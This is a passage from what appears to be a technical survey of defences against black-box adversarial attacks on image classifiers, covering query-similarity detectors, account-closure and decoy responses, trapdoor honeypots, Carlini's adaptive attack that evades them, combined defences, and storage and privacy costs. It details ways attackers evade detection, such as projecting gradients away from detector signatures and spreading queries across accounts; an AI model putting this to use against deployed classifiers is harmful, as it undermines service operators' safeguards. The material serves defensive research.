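Some attackers leave no suspicious sequence of queries. A transfer attack may consist of one finished image, and noise is unlikely to correct the label if that image lies well past the decision boundary. An attacker who will accept a mistake on any picture can send ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues point out that their classifier was wrong on 8% of images, so this attacker would expect to find an error after about 13.

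Chen and colleagues also tested a hybrid attack that falls between these cases. The attacker adds enough noise to one picture to keep the queries fairly far apart, collects 8,192 labels, and trains a small substitute network on them. Adversarial examples built on the substitute fooled the target model 14% of the time, and the attack triggered 82 detections, about half the usual rate per query. The researchers told the attacker how much noise to use, but a version aiming for a chosen class still failed.

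### Responding to an alarm

| Response | What the attacker learns | Cost to a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account at once | Which query raised the alarm | Loses the account |
| Close the account later | Roughly when an alarm occurred | Loses the account |
| Reject the query | Whether that query was too similar to an earlier one | Gets no answer for that picture |
| Slow the answer down | The same as a rejection, if only flagged queries are slow | Has to wait |
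| Answer from a decoy | Nothing directly, but known images may expose the decoy | May get wrong answers without warning |

Rejections give the attacker the most frequent feedback, and the adaptive attacks of 2023 exploited it. Closing an account gives much less, which Chen and colleagues estimate at about 5.6 bits of information.

They suggested hiding when an account was detected by closing it only when its total number of queries reaches the next power of two. With at most $2^{20}$ queries per account, there are 21 possible closing points, which reveal at most $\log_2 21\approx4.4$ bits. But the attacker keeps getting answers until the account closes, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

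Chen and colleagues also considered closing points that are 10% apart. These give the attacker at most 10% more free queries, so their best attack would still need about 88 accounts instead of 97. But the limit on what each closure reveals is then 6.7 bits. This is higher than the estimate for immediate closure, so their calculation doesn't show that this schedule hides anything.

Delaying answers inconveniences honest customers less. A two-second delay hardly matters to someone who sends one picture, but it adds about eight hours to a Boundary Attack of 14,720 queries, because each query depends on the answer to the previous one. NES can send all the probes for one gradient estimate at the same time, so a delay slows it much less.

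A decoy gives the attacker no obvious signal to adapt to, and Rajagopal and Nirmala wanted to use one to learn about the attack. It is hard to choose how similar the decoy should be to the real model. If it is an accurate network trained on the same pictures, honest customers lose little after a false alarm, but adversarial examples built on it may transfer to the real model. The attacker would then not need to train a substitute model for a transfer attack. A very different or inaccurate decoy reduces that risk, but it harms honest customers more and is easier for the attacker to recognise.

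### Honeypots inside the model

A defender can also put the decoy inside the real classifier. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) deliberately train weaknesses, called trapdoors, into a network. An attacker's search should find these before the network's natural weaknesses, and the defender knows what the trapdoors look like.

The defender chooses a faint pattern $\Delta$, such as a few small squares of random noise, for each class $y_t$ to be protected. Training then minimises

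$$\ell\big(y,F(x)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(y_t,F(x+\Delta)\big),$$

so the network $F$ labels clean pictures correctly but assigns any picture containing the pattern to $y_t$. The defender records the average activations $S_\Delta$ that the pattern produces near the network's output. When a new input arrives, the system compares its activations $g(x)$ with this signature and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between $g(x)$ and $S_\Delta$ is above a threshold.

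Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces. With a trapdoor for every class, the system caught at least 94% of adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 5%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04 percentage points. That false positive rate is high for a busy service, since a million harmless queries would cause 50,000 false alarms.

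Unlike a query detector, a trapdoor can catch some transfer attacks. When Shan and colleagues trained a substitute on the answers of a protected traffic-sign classifier, the substitute learned the trapdoor too, and the system caught more than 95% of the adversarial examples built on it. Examples built on a model without trapdoors would be harder to catch, but at most 3% of them reached the attacker's chosen class on the protected model. Such targeted examples often transfer poorly between ordinary networks too, so the low rate doesn't show that the model would resist untargeted ones.

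An adaptive attack defeated the basic version. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) kept the budget of 8 brightness steps and searched for images that both fool the classifier and avoid the signature. He measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Combining the two goals into one objective reduced the AUC to 0.46. Shan's team had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference.

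His improved attack works on one goal at a time.

1. If the classifier already gets the image wrong, the attacker takes a step that makes its activations less like the signature.
2. Otherwise, the attacker takes a step that increases the classifier's error, after removing the part of the step that would affect detection.

With $g_x$ as the gradient of the classification error and $g_d$ as the gradient of the similarity to the signature, the direction in step 2 is

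$$g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d.$$

(The formula in the paper divides by $\|g_x\|\,\|g_d\|$ instead, which removes the overlap exactly only if both gradients have the same length.) This attack reduced the AUC to 0.02, so the detector almost always rated adversarial examples as less suspicious than clean images. It caught none of them even at a false positive rate of 10%. The attack took Carlini two and a half hours from first reading the code.

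Keeping the signature secret did not help. Ordinary attacks produce images whose activations resemble the signature, so an attacker can estimate it by averaging those activations.

Shan and colleagues responded by adding more trapdoors per class and comparing a random selection of neurons for each query. They had found that about 900 neurons sampled from the later layers were enough to detect over 96% of ordinary attacks, so each query can use a different selection. They describe their results against the new attacks as preliminary. Carlini did not analyse the amended version, which is why he calls his result a partial break. An attacker could try averaging the detection gradient over many random selections, as in expectation over transformation.

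### Measured combinations

The best improvement from combining two detectors comes from Park and colleagues' GWAD+, which puts a simple similarity filter in front of GWAD. When the attacker mixed in ten harmless pictures per attack query, the filter removed all the harmless pictures, which raised detection from almost zero to over 99%.

The filter worked because the harmless pictures were unrelated to the image under attack. An attacker might instead use pictures with the same outlines as that image but different colours or brightness. The filter compares outlines, so it would probably pass these pictures on to GWAD, where they could disrupt the pattern of angles again.

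Chen and colleagues combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples built on several other networks. They wanted the training to stop transfer attacks and the detector to catch query attacks. The success rate of a one-step transfer attack fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, and that of a stronger one from 59.1% to 16.4%. However, the model's error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

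Adversarial training also made the Boundary Attack slightly harder. Its success rate fell from 100% to 95% of images, and the average number of queries rose from 14,720 to 19,928. Detections rose from 288 to 391 because the attack sent more queries and the detector still caught it at the maximum rate. This is a small, measured example of one defence forcing the attacker to send more queries and another detecting them, although the first defence was adversarial training, not randomness.

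In malware detection, *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several indicators of an attack. Rashid and Such found that detectors designed for other fields performed much worse on malware, where attackers have to change programs instead of pixels. MalProtect reduced the share of attacks that evaded detection by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware.

Rajagopal and Nirmala suggest SHIELD, a defence from 2018, as an optional fourth layer for their design, but they report no measurements of the combined system. SHIELD compresses images with randomly varying strength and classifies them with networks trained on compressed images, so it already combines randomness with a kind of look-alike.

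Adding layers does not necessarily make a system strong. In 2017, He and colleagues found that combining weak defences did not produce a strong one. An attacker can search for a single perturbation that beats every layer, just as one perturbation may fool every network in a pool. Layers help if beating one makes another harder to beat. This may be true of noise and similarity detection, because repeating queries helps an attacker overcome noise but makes the attack easier to detect.

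No available test from 2025 or 2026 seems to combine randomised answers with a query detector. The closest is a detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026, which randomises how it compares queries but doesn't change the model's answers. They tested it against an attack that searches for the smallest amount of noise that avoids detection, and the randomness made the attack select too little. For HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10, it selected noise of up to 13.7 brightness steps, compared with 14.9 without the randomness. But the attack failed against both versions, so the experiment doesn't show that the randomness improved protection.

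A direct test would run the same attacks against noise alone, detection alone, and both together. It would also have to vary the number of repeats and how strongly the attacker disguises them, because the settings that work best against either defence alone may work poorly against both.

### Latency, storage and privacy

Choosing one network from a pool or adding noise takes almost no extra time per query. Detection can also be fast. Lee and colleagues report that checking 30,000 queries takes about one minute for CIFAR-10 and two and a half minutes for ImageNet, or 2 and 5 milliseconds per query. However, the test they describe adds up to only 8,000 queries per run. If that number is right, the times are 7.5 and 19 milliseconds.

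Using diffusion for the look-alike stage makes it far slower, because each query then takes about 100 network passes. A service could save time by purifying only the queries that its detector flags, but the detector would usually miss a transfer attack, so those queries wouldn't be purified. Attackers would also learn from the slower response that the detector had flagged them.

Storage is cheap if the service keeps short codes instead of pictures. Chen and colleagues considered a customer who sends 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, or 10.8 million in total. The codes would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost about 14 cents a month to store at 2019 prices, compared with about 1.6 terabytes for uncompressed 224 by 224 colour pictures. Lee and colleagues needed at most 7.5 megabytes for their similarity records and 17.9 megabytes for stored scores, but they limited how many sequences the system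 kept and how long each could grow.

Short codes also reduce the privacy risk of storing customers' pictures, which Chen and colleagues mention only briefly, but they don't remove it. Someone who obtained the codes and the encoder could check whether a customer had sent a particular picture. Similarly, a secret salt protects hashed fingerprints only as long as it stays secret.

A query store shared by all customers can also reveal what other customers have sent, even to an outsider who hasn't broken into the service. Suppose someone has a copy of a private photograph and submits it once from a new account. If the service rejects it as too similar to an earlier query, another customer has probably sent the same picture, though the rejection could be a false alarm. Keeping a separate store for each account prevents this, but it lets an attacker avoid detection by spreading queries over many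 accounts.

Deleting records sooner reduces the privacy risk but shortens the time an attacker must wait to avoid detection. If the service kept queries for 24 hours instead of 100, the best attack by Chen and colleagues would need about three months to avoid every alarm, instead of more than a year.
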